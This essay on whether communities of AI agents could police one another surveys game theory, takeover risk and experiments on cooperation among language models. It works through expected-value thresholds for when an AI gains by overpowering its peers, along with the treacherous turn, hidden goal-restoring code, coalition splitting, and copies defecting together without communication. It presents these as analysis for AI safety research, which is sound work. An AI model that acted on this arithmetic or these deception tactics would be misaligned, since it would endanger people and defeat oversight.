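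### Can the others trust what they see?

An AI would often do better by pretending to change its goals than by changing them. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might even change them but hide a virus near its code to restore the old goals later. The changed AI would sincerely want to keep its promises and might not know about the virus, so its partners could not rely on its sincerity.

Finding such a trick could be very hard. Match only has to compare two texts, but an AI that deals with different kinds of AI has to work out what their code will do. No method can do this for every program. Neural networks are particularly hard to read because their behaviour depends on a huge set of learned numbers. Publishing these numbers lets others copy and test the network, but doesn't reveal its goals.

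Miller and colleagues expect that many AIs would therefore choose goals and code that are easy to verify. AIs that didn't want to reveal everything could submit their code to a neutral program that reports only their goals. The community would then have to trust this program, so it would again face the problem of who watches the watchers.

AIs also have good reasons to keep some things private. Miller and colleagues describe an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one. If the attacker can't tell which it is, it will only raid the surrounding fields. An AI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever this is true, so its silence reveals weakness and it loses the castle half the time. An AI that can lie always loses its fields but never its castle. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment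 Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* offers a possible solution, in which AIs commit to disclosing private information only under certain conditions.

In a conflict, an AI might want to be as hard to understand as possible. When rivals all do this, they waste resources trying to predict one another. Omohundro called this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and thought the waste would give all sides a reason to make peace. But AIs that expected a conflict would have reason to stay hard to understand, and would find it risky to give up that defence before their rivals did.

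Reading an AI's code helps only if that is the code it runs. Tennenholtz avoided this problem by assuming a shared computer that runs the submitted programs. An AI with its own hardware could publish an honest program and run a different one, or run the honest program while a secret copy cheated. Omohundro's list of useful technologies included systems and neutral escrow agents with provable limits on what they can do. These might help where every member uses approved machines, but the community would also have to find any hidden machines.

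### Similar or different members?

Goertzel and Pitt's proposal works best if the AIs are similar, because similar AIs understand one another more easily and agree more often about what counts as going astray. Similar AIs may also cooperate more readily. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe an AI that plays a single prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Since the copy will probably make the same choice, the AI might decide to cooperate. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is rational, because the AI's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. AIs that reasoned this way could cooperate with their copies without repeated play, reputations or punishment.

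But similar AIs are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose nine AIs each have an 80% chance of noticing that a tenth is misbehaving, and the community acts if at least five notice. If their errors are independent, the community will act about 98% of the time. If the nine are exact copies that see the same evidence, they will all notice or all miss it, so the chance is 80%, the same as with a single monitor. If the tenth is also a copy, the nine may share the fault that made it misbehave.

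One compromise would be to follow the example of BitTorrent, whose programs differ internally but use the same protocol. AIs could likewise have different designs and training but use common formats for agreements and inspections. This would reduce the risk of shared faults, although the formats themselves could have faults. It would also lose some benefits of similarity, because agreeing on a format for describing plans is much easier than understanding a very different mind.

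Diversity is a weaker protection against collusion when AIs can read one another's code. Having different goals may make it harder for them to agree on a plan, but they can enforce a conspiracy as easily as an honest contract. Human conspirators have to worry that one of them will inform on the rest, whereas these AIs could check in advance that none of them would, for instance by all running a program that punishes informers. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that cooperation among AIs is sometimes undesirable, as when the pricing programs of competing firms keep prices high. A community that relies on its members to police one another would therefore need their code to be readable by everyone, not just by partners they choose.

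## What happens when one AI can gain by defecting?

A community of AIs punishes an offender by taking away future benefits such as trade, help and a good reputation. This restrains an AI only as long as it expects those benefits to be worth more than whatever it could take now. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a cheat gets only 2 extra points in one round and then has to face the same partners again, so a high enough δ keeps it honest. But an AI that could overpower all its partners would never have to face them again.

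### The takeover calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.9 and an AI gets 3 points a round by cooperating, which is worth 30 in total if cooperation continues forever. It could instead try to overpower the others, and success would be worth 200. If it fails, the others stop cooperating with it and it gets 1 point a round, worth 10 in total.

If its chance of success is *p*, the attempt is worth 200*p* + 10(1 − *p*) on average. This is more than the 30 from cooperating when *p* is above 20/190, or about 10.5%. If the others destroy the AI after a failed attempt, failure is worth nothing, and *p* must be above 30/200, or 15%. In general, if cooperation is worth C, success S and failure F, an attempt is worth more than cooperating when *p* is greater than (C − F)/(S − F).

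| Value of success | Threshold if failure leaves 10 | Threshold if failure leaves 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 50% |
| 200 | 10.5% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The size of the prize affects whether defecting is worthwhile more than the severity of the punishment does. Destroying the defector instead of shunning it raises the chance of success it needs by only a few points when the prize is 200, and by one point when the prize is 1,000. If the prize is worth less than 30, no chance of success is high enough to make defecting worthwhile.

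Destruction may also deter an AI less than it would deter a person. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) points out that an AI may not mind being shut down if it expects its builders to give a similar goal to the next one. If this raises the value of failure from 0 to 28 points, trying for the 200-point prize is worthwhile even when the chance of success is just over 1%.

Patience doesn't deter a takeover the way it deters ordinary cheating, because the gains from a successful takeover can last for the rest of the game. When δ is 0.9, a prize of 200 is worth 20 points a round. Suppose the AI gets 3 points a round for cooperating, 20 after a successful takeover and 1 after a failed one. A higher δ raises all three totals in the same proportion, so whatever δ is, the AI gains more on average by attempting a takeover than by cooperating if its chance of success is above 2/19, about 10.5%.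 Hall hoped that long lives would make AIs more careful about consequences, but a long-lived AI would also have longer to benefit from a successful takeover.

*Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) argues that whether an AI will attack depends mainly on how these three outcomes compare. Shulman was responding to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, and found its argument less worrying for AIs that might be able to threaten humanity but could not be confident of winning. Such an AI is less likely to succeed and has less reason to try. This is right, but it is less reassuring when the prize is large. With 1,000 points at stake, an AI would risk destruction even if it expected to fail 96 times out of 100.

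People seldom risk everything they have for a small chance of much more, partly because extra resources matter less to them the more they have. Bostrom observes that a state will typically not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much. An AI that valued every square mile equally would be indifferent between keeping its territory and taking that gamble, and it would take the gamble if the chance were 11%.

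### Waiting for better odds

An AI may expect its chance of a successful attack to improve. Suppose the chance is 12% now and will be 50% in ten rounds, with the same payoffs as before and a failed attack earning 10 points. Attacking now is worth about 33 points, slightly more than the 30 it would get from cooperating forever. Cooperating for ten rounds and then attacking is worth about 56. The AI therefore waits, and for ten rounds it makes the same moves as an AI that would never attack.

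This is why past cooperation is weak evidence of future cooperation. Imagine a community of 100 AIs, of which 60 are sincere, 20 cheat whenever they see a small gain, and 20 are waiting for better odds before they attack. After many dealings, it has caught and expelled all the petty cheats. The remaining 80 have perfect records, but a quarter of them are waiting to attack, compared with a fifth of the original community. A good record rules out only petty cheating. It may even improve a waiting AI's odds, because others will entrust more to an AI with a good record.

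Bostrom calls the moment when such an AI stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". He criticised the idea of testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it if it behaves well, since friendly and unfriendly AIs would both behave well in order to get out. He also warned that if driverless trucks have fewer accidents as their software improves, people may wrongly conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. He replied that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* says that a weaker agent prefers to coordinate and trade with others, while an agent above some level of capability can get more by other means.

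The AI need not have planned to deceive anyone. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money, but later it becomes capable enough to see that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. This is a problem for Goertzel and Pitt's hope that AIs would catch one another's bad intentions by reading one another's minds, because a peer that inspected this AI before then would find no plan to implant electrodes. The peer would have to notice that the goal itself was dangerous.

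Waiting is also risky, however, because a rival might take over first or the AI's makers might replace it. If it has a 30% chance of being replaced in each round, its chance of lasting ten rounds is less than 3%. It then does better to attack at once, even with only a 12% chance of success. Failed attacks by insecure AIs might therefore give everyone else some warning.

But making AIs insecure on purpose would be a mistake. The same 30% risk makes honest cooperation worth much less to an AI, because it may not be around to benefit. If a successful takeover would end the risk, the threshold for attacking falls from 10.5% to about 3%. Frequent threats of replacement could therefore provoke attacks from AIs that would otherwise keep cooperating.

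### When the others can no longer respond

Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead big enough for complete world domination. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that other AGIs could not restrain one that gained such a lead in a hard takeoff, but they hoped the others might act before then. In a community of similar AIs, a single member might have trouble subverting the resources the others would need for an "immune response or social reprisal".

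The time the others have to respond depends mostly on how fast the leader grows. Suppose ten AIs are equally powerful until one starts doubling its power every month while the others stay the same. It will be stronger than the other nine together in a little over three months. In a community of a hundred, this takes less than seven months, and in a community of a thousand, about ten. Making the community a hundred times larger therefore gives it only about seven more months. If the leader doubles its power every day, these months become days, and the others have to notice what is happening, agree on a response and carry it out in that time.

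Goertzel and Pitt also wanted AGIs to have a built-in motivation to consult humans and other AGIs before rewriting themselves, though they admitted this might slow the AGIs' improvement. Consultation would give the community earlier warning, but an AI that skipped it would gain an advantage by improving faster than those that waited for advice.

Even a modest lead can become decisive if progress speeds up. Bostrom imagines two projects that each need a year to get from a human-level AI to one far more capable than all of humanity. After nine months, each AI reaches what he calls the crossover, where its own work begins to drive most of its improvement. If one project starts six months before the other, it finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom compares this to two cyclists on a hill, who move further apart when the first reaches the top and starts down the other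 side.

A lead of six months would not be unusual. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, including the atomic bomb, satellites and human spaceflight. The second country was one month to about five years behind the first. He concluded that two projects would almost never go through a takeoff at the same time if takeoffs lasted only days or weeks, and that several probably would if takeoffs lasted decades. If they lasted months or a few years, either outcome was possible.

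### Hall's decade

Economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the speed of self-improvement at length online in late 2008 and later published the debate as a book. A year earlier, Hall had estimated that a full decade would probably pass between the first general AIs able to improve themselves and AIs significantly more capable than humans.

One of his reasons was hardware. In 2007 he thought only the ten or so largest supercomputers could run an AI of roughly human ability, and their owners had not bought them for AI experiments. Another was that automatic programming was among the least developed parts of AI, so he expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers. Even an AI that could do computer science would at first add just one more scientist to a field with many already. Progress would speed up noticeably only when AIs contributed about as much as all human researchers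 combined. Finally, new theories take years to turn into working software, and early versions are slow and full of bugs.

Hall allowed for two exceptions. Criminals might run an AI on a large number of hijacked computers, though he thought they would be too busy fighting for control of the machines to build one first. Or Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, might be right that a mind needs much less computing power than most people assumed. If somebody then found a simple learning method that could improve itself, almost any business or university would have enough hardware to run it.

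Hall's estimate compares AIs with humans, so it doesn't settle whether one AI could get far ahead of the others. If AIs take ten years to surpass humans, they might do so together, or one might pull ahead in the ninth year. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) lists three ways a sudden jump could happen: AIs might cross a threshold beyond which they can improve their software ever faster, they might use fast hardware to design faster hardware, or someone might discover how to run an AI on far less hardware.

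The last of these is a particular problem for Hall, because it doesn't require an AI that can program. If one of ten equal AIs got a method for running a hundred copies of itself on the same machines, it would outnumber the other nine by about eleven to one until they learned the method too. Hall's point that early software is inefficient suggests that such a discovery would be possible.

Hall was also wrong about which jobs would come first. By 2026 AI systems had become capable programmers, and AI companies were using them in their own research, although people still directed much of the work. Several companies also had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another. This fits the premise that there will be many AIs of roughly equal power better than it fits the prediction that one project will leave the rest behind. But Bostrom's example also starts with gaps of a few months,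 so such gaps are reassuring only if progress does not accelerate sharply later.

### Coalitions against a leader

If one party pulls ahead slowly enough, the others can combine against it. Commenters on *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace's 2014 post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, discussed the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One thought this requirement too strong because controlling a small part of the economy, such as the armies, might be enough. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the programs that cooperate by finding proofs, noted that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought that, unless the change was very fast, a firm that dominated the economy was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize everyone else's.

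Christiano did see one way a small group could suddenly matter. If AI research became far more important than other activities, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might have 90% of the relevant resources. He thought this was unlikely, especially if people saw it coming.

The member who had questioned the requirement replied that an AI could also steal, or keep its opponents from working together, as the Italian mafia did by gaining influence inside the police. Joshua Fox gave the example of Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that disease and many local allies had helped the Spaniards. Some years later, Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too, for instance by advising one side in a human war.

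The Spanish conquests are a better warning because the Spaniards had allies, and a powerful AI could also win by recruiting some of the others. Suppose one of ten AIs has grown to four times the power of each of the rest. The other nine together can still defeat it, by 9 to 4, but if three of them join it, its side wins by 7 to 6. The leader may offer each of the three more than it could get by staying loyal. They would have reason to refuse if they expected the leader to turn on them next, as the Spaniards did with their allies. But if the leader could prove its intentions by publishing its code, it might be able to reassure them, and the methods that help AIs keep honest agreements would then help it split the coalition.

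### Making an attack less attractive

The community can also try to change the payoffs. Omohundro's point that conflict is wasteful, from a 2009 talk abstract on his site Self-Aware Systems, applies here too. If a fight would destroy half of the 200-point prize, the threshold rises from 10.5% to about 22%.

This protection weakens as the leader's advantage grows. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thinks it may have been able to achieve a decisive advantage. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike. The United States instead proposed putting nuclear technology under international control, which Stalin rejected. It held back from a war of conquest partly because the death and destruction would have been almost unthinkable. Bostrom argues that a first strike would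 be much more tempting to a power that could disarm everyone else by pressing a button, without killing anyone or damaging anything.

Shulman suggested two other methods, one of which is to build AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy. If an AI has all it wants at 35 points, it gains nothing from the other 165, so attacking is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 80%. This may be the best protection, because it reduces what an AI of any strength could gain by attacking. However, designers would have to get the limit right, and an AI that wanted to be certain of keeping its 35 points might still want to disarm its neighbours.

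Shulman's other proposal was to make credible commitments that narrow the difference between cooperating and winning. If the others guarantee the AI 100 points for cooperating, the threshold rises to about 47%. The AI will not believe the guarantee unless it holds even after the AI stops being dangerous. The guarantee also gives other AIs a reason to become dangerous to get the same offer.

### Defecting together

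Instead of one AI attacking all the others alone, several might attack together, which improves their odds but requires them to share the prize. If two AIs split the 200 points equally, each gets 100 and needs a chance of success above 22%. If six of ten split them, each gets only about 33, barely more than the 30 from cooperating, and needs a chance above 86%. But six against four might well have such odds. A group is most dangerous when it is just large enough to win and still leaves many others to take from.

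Bostrom describes another difficulty for conspirators. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty could then do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five to the remaining fifteen. Anyone invited to join the original sixty might therefore lose power in a later round. Many may decide to uphold the existing rules, even if they would gain from the first step. This gives a community of AIs with different goals some stability even if none of them is benevolent. However, AIs that could bind themselves by showing their code might agree in advance to stop after the first step.

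Copies of one AI that all want the same result in the world have no reason to betray one another, because it doesn't matter to any of them which copy controls the resources. Bostrom similarly argues that the parts of a single AI can be perfectly loyal, unlike employees, so rivals cannot bribe one part to inform on the rest. But copies would still have something to fight over if each had goals about itself, such as wanting resources for itself.

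Copying also means that there can be fewer independent parties than AIs. As Sotala and Yampolskiy note, an AI that was expensive to develop may be cheap to copy, so a successful design could spread quickly. If seven out of ten AIs are copies with a common goal, the community has only four independent parties, and one of them is stronger than the other three combined. This could happen without any AI attempting a takeover, if most customers bought the best system.

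Monitoring would also be less effective against copies. Human conspirators have to contact one another, and a spy can intercept their messages. Copies that see the same evidence are likely to reach the same conclusion at about the same time, so they could begin to defect together without communicating.

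## Do AI agents develop reciprocity when they deal with one another?

No AI was capable enough to test these arguments on when Hall, Waser and Omohundro made them. Researchers now test them on large language models, programs that learn to predict text. To play the prisoner's dilemma, a model reads the rules and the moves so far and replies with its next move. Such experiments can show whether AIs cooperate, keep cooperating when some players defect, and punish other players. It is harder to tell where the cooperation came from, because the models have learned from human writing about fairness, trust and the prisoner's dilemma itself.

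### Ten rounds with a known end

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that the models knew would last ten rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Humans who play a single round cooperate about 37% of the time.

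The two models faced different opponents. Sixteen models, most of them small and cheap, played one another as well as simple programs such as tit-for-tat. Nine stronger models, including Opus 4.6, played only the simple programs, with one trial in each setting. But the difference in opponents can't explain most of the gap, because the models also responded very differently to the same treatment. The table shows how often three of them cooperated.

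| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Opus 4.6 plays much like tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Pro also reciprocates, but it stops in the last round, when the opponent can no longer retaliate. It cooperated in 87% of first rounds and in more than half of all rounds up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. This is a small-scale example of instrumental benevolence, and an observer who saw only the first nine rounds would have had trouble distinguishing it from real benevolence. GPT-5 Nano hardly reciprocates at all. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its opponent had defected (22%) than after its opponent had cooperated (14%).

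Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, because it often cooperated in the last round, when humans do so only 10% to 20% of the time. Another explanation, which Affonso doesn't rule out, is that the model doesn't apply backward induction. If it ignored the fact that the game was ending and kept responding at the rates in the table, it would cooperate in 57% of last rounds as long as its opponents had cooperated in about 59% of the rounds just before. Some of those opponents were programs that defect often, so this is quite possible, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

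### When the future gets shorter

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied the chance that a match would end after each round. They began with two copies each of ten classic programs and two language models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. After each phase of matches, high-scoring players gained copies and low-scoring players lost them. The models knew the payoffs and the chance of another round.

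| Chance of another round | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 75% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 25% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Cooperating with tit-for-tat is worthwhile when the chance of another round is above a threshold of 2/3. Chances of 90% and 75% are above it and 25% is far below it, so Gemini changed its behaviour roughly where the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini became more cooperative when cooperation was no longer worthwhile, and it was extinct by the third phase of the short-match tournament. That tournament ended with 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of suspicious tit-for-tat.

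This is the clearest test of whether cooperators do better than defectors, and the result depended on the conditions, which fits the theory. When matches were long, GPT-4o mini grew from two copies to three while Gemini stayed at two. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so one extra copy is weak evidence, but the extinction is harder to attribute to chance. In another tournament with long matches, Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku each cooperated more than 92% of the time.

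People might like to have an AI such as GPT-4o mini, which kept cooperating when it had nothing to gain, but selection removed it for that reason. If users or companies replace agents that earn less than their rivals, they may keep the Gemini models and lose agents like GPT-4o mini. The loss would be greatest in markets where the parties seldom deal with each other twice.

### Forgiveness, wording and memory

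Older models already differed in how they responded to defection. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. In each round, a player scored 10 points for exploiting a cooperator, 8 for mutual cooperation, 5 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. GPT-4 scored 90 points in total, compared with the 72 it would have scored by forgiving the program at once.

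GPT-4's continued defection looks more like exploitation than caution. To test whether it had missed that the other player had resumed cooperating, the researchers told it in advance that this player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in every round. Changing the labels, the units or the cover story made little difference, but GPT-4 began to cooperate again when the researchers mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

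One sentence in the instructions can therefore make an unforgiving player forgiving. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, concludes that extra information in the prompt easily influences how models play. Models from the same company can also differ. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) found in *Nicer than Humans* that Meta's Llama 2 was more cooperative than people usually are and tolerated opponents that defected less than 30% of the time, while its successor, Llama 3, was uncooperative and exploitative unless the opponent always cooperated.

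*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a tournament in which language models played against 240 classic strategies and did at least as well as the best of them, such as tit-for-tat. The models also detected changes in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds.

Hall hoped that better records of one another's conduct would help AIs cooperate, but *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that longer recall weakens the intention to cooperate. In its experiments, seven freely available models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and could see from none to 80 of the previous rounds. The conditions were close to ideal for reciprocity, since players kept the same partners and each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. A player can learn more about its partner from a longer record, but it also finds more old defections to hold against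 that partner, which may explain the result.

### Cooperators among aggressors

A tournament with only a few hostile players is an easy test. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used newer models to repeat an experiment by Willis and colleagues that includes a harder test. Four models wrote strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some deliberately aggressive, some cooperative and some neutral. The strategies then competed as programs in matches of 1,000 rounds.

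Zúñiga Bolívar put these programs into simulated populations of twelve agents, in which agents with higher scores left more copies, and ran each simulation until all twelve had the same attitude. Each condition had 500 runs. The table gives the share of runs in which the aggressive agents took over, for strategies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in response to the basic prompt. The last column gives the share expected if scores made no difference.

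| Aggressive agents at the start | No mistakes | One move in ten goes wrong | Chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 2% | 24% | 33% |
| 8 of 12 | 12% | 60% | 67% |

When there were no mistakes, the cooperators nearly always won, even when they began as a small minority. The neutral agents in effect acted like cooperators, since they cooperated with cooperators and with each other in almost every round. This supports Axelrod's claim that a group of cooperators can establish itself among defectors.

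But when one move in ten went wrong, most of this advantage disappeared. In runs with mistakes where aggressive agents started with eight of the twelve places, they took over between 52% and 77% of the time, depending on the model and prompt. So scores had only a modest effect, and sometimes helped the aggressive agents. Real agents misread messages and miss deadlines, and their partners can't always tell an accident from a betrayal. An error rate of 10% is high, though, and better agents might make fewer mistakes or use more forgiving strategies.

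In another condition, the models criticised and rewrote their own strategies before the contest. With Sonnet 4.6's strategies and no mistakes, this raised the share of runs that the aggressors won from 2% to 23% when they started with four places, and from 12% to 59% when they started with eight. The extra thought mainly made the aggressive programs more competent, as their instructions asked, whereas Waser expected more thought to lead to better behaviour. But the rewritten aggressors also gained by fighting one another less. They averaged 2.4 points a round against one another, up from 1.0, so a population of them would waste much less than a population of the originals.

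These simulations measure how well strategies survive once somebody has written them, not which strategy a model would choose if left to itself. Results may also change in bigger populations. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that when Willis and colleagues moved to hundreds of agents that learn from one another, newer models made outcomes worse.

### Reputation over generations

A society of AIs would also need indirect reciprocity, because many of its members would deal with each other only once. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether it would develop over generations. Twelve copies of one model each began with 10 units of a resource. In every round, half of them could give some of their units to a partner, who received twice the amount given. They paired the agents so that partners would not meet again, but each donor could see how much its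 partner had given in the previous round, and a little about how that partner's previous partner had behaved before that.

After twelve rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own versions and joined the survivors for the next generation. The agents had a lot to gain from generosity, since the average agent would have finished with 30,720 units if everyone had given everything away each time.

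Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's societies became richer on average, Gemini 1.5 Flash's changed little and GPT-4o's became less generous. But cooperation took hold in only three of Claude's five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Five runs are too few to locate a threshold, but a difference of a few percentage points at the start may have decided the outcome. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a similar effect in simulations of agents on a social network, where the number of agents able to sustain cooperation fell suddenly from all to none as conditions changed gradually.

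#### Punishment

In a second version of the game, a donor could spend some of its own resources to destroy twice as much of its partner's. Claude's societies ended up richer with this option, and Gemini's much poorer. Gemini punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o in 1.65% and Claude in 0.06%. If these figures cover all the encounters in five runs, Claude punished about four times in 7,200. Perhaps the possibility of punishment kept its agents generous, but with so few runs and such large differences among them, Claude's improvement could be luck. The harm to Gemini's societies is easier to explain, because for each unit a punisher spent, the society lost that unit and two of the partner's.

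Donors also punished others in a way that used less of their own resources, by giving less to those who had been stingy. For this to work, others have to distinguish a donor who refuses to help a cheat from one who is just selfish. Suppose Ann refuses to help Bob, who never helps anyone. Under a rule that biologists call image scoring, Ann's reputation suffers, so she has a reason to help Bob. Under another rule, simple standing, Ann can refuse without harming her reputation, because Bob's is bad. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) found that newer versions of most model families were moving from image scoring towards simple standing, which makes cooperation easier to maintain. It also found that nearly all models' judgements varied with the gender and cultural background that a person's name suggested, so a reputation system run by such models could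 treat people unfairly even if it were stable.

Vallinder and Hughes's agents could trust the records they saw. Real agents would often have to rely on what others tell them. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies this case by letting self-interested agents gossip publicly about partners they will never meet again. Gossip can spread an agent's reputation beyond those who have dealt with it directly, but only if agents have reason to tell the truth.

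#### A shared lake

Reciprocity is also harder in groups that share something they can use up. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues put five language-model agents in charge of a simulated lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents chose how much to catch and talked with one another, and the remaining fish doubled, up to a limit of 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the fish never run out. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, which is less than the 60 tons they need for the third.

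Most of the models emptied the lake, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. They did better when the prompt had them consider what would happen if everybody acted the same way. The models Piatti and colleagues used are now old, but the failure is still informative because the agents could talk to each other and would all have gained from restraint. They failed partly because they lacked foresight, and Waser expected intelligence to cure this sort of failure.

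### Conventions and committed minorities

Some norms can emerge without punishment or reputation. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery and colleagues (2025) repeatedly paired language-model agents at random and had each choose a name from a list. Both gained if they chose the same name and lost if they didn't. The agents remembered only their own recent encounters, and nobody told them they belonged to a larger population. Whole populations still settled on a single name. Sometimes they favoured particular names even though individual agents had shown no preference at the start.

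This is good evidence that AIs can develop shared norms through local dealings, without central direction, so part of premise 4 is right. But nobody gains by breaking these norms, just as nobody gains by breaking Omohundro's rule about which side of the road to drive on. They are therefore little evidence of whether AIs would keep a rule when it was against their interest.

The researchers then added agents that always chose a different name. Enough of them could overturn the convention for everybody, though the number needed varied widely from model to model. To see how this can happen, suppose each ordinary agent copies whatever most of its last five partners chose. If 10% of the population is committed to a new name, only about 1% of the others will have met it in at least three of their last five encounters, and the change stops there. If 25% is committed, about 10% of the others will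 switch. They then help to convert more, and soon the whole population has changed.

A small organised group could therefore improve a bad convention or ruin a good one just by holding its position more stubbornly than the rest. This is a problem for Goertzel and Pitt even if most members are sound, because they relied on the majority to correct members that go astray.

### Agents that start from nothing

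Language models have already learned human ideas before they play these games, so agents that learn from scratch by trial and error are a better test of whether reciprocity appears by itself. The simplest of these agents don't develop it. Suppose two of them begin by choosing at random. Against a random partner, cooperating earns an average of 1.5 points a round and defecting earns 3, so each agent learns to defect. After that, a single attempt to cooperate loses a point, so neither has any reason to try again.

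The same thing can happen even when the agents' goals are nearly identical to each other's and to those of the humans they serve. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AIs that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the service is only as good as the worse part. Each AI values the overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 points for being the lower of the two, or 2 points if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. Either can then get 10 by dropping to 6, after which the other does better by dropping to 5, and so on. Ordinary learning methods that consider only the learner's own score end with both at 0, where each gets 2 points and the service is worthless to the humans.

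Scarcity can also make independent learners more aggressive. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo and colleagues trained two agents to collect apples in a simple video game where each could temporarily knock the other out with a beam. The agents learned to use the beam more when apples were scarce.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), Foerster and colleagues built agents that took into account that their partner was learning too. An ordinary learner adjusts its behaviour to do better against the partner as it is now. These agents also estimated how their own behaviour would affect what the partner learned next. If an agent rewards cooperation and punishes defection, its partner will learn to cooperate, and both will gain. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such agents learned to play something like tit-for-tat, whereas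 independent learners mostly defected.

The original method needed a model of how the partner learns. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans et al., 2024) reduced this need with agents that watch a partner over many games and respond to how it changes. So reciprocity can arise among AIs without a human example to copy. But these demonstrations use small games with few players, and the researchers had to look for a learning method that would produce reciprocity. An engineer who trained each agent separately to earn as much as possible would have no particular reason to use such a method.

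### Inherited or evolved?

Simple learners tend to defect, so something else must explain why language models cooperate. The obvious candidate is their training data, which includes Axelrod's work on cooperation, or at least many summaries of it. The preprint of *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) notes that the models' play may reflect norms and values in the human culture they learned from.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue against part of this explanation. They reason that a model can't look up the best reply to another language model or know in advance when a random ending will come, and that the models' stated reasons often included the time horizon and the opponent's likely strategy. This is a fair argument against mere recitation, but it doesn't show that the models discovered reciprocity for themselves. Somebody who has learned from a textbook that short games favour defection can apply the lesson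 to an opponent that isn't in the textbook. Disguising the game has the same limitation, because a model that doesn't recognise the prisoner's dilemma can still draw on everything else that people have written about keeping promises and getting even.

Cooperation that responds to incentives should fall when the incentives are removed. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared people with five small, freely available models. When partners kept changing, which left little reason to build a relationship, humans cooperated 28.5% of the time and several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time. GPT-4o mini's generosity in very short matches fits this pattern. These models seem to have learned that cooperation is good without learning when it benefits them.

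The companies' further training matters too, judging by the differences between successive models. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so size may also matter. But cooperation did not steadily rise or fall in newer models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence alone makes AIs more cooperative. None of these models was developed in a society of AIs that rewarded or punished its predecessors.

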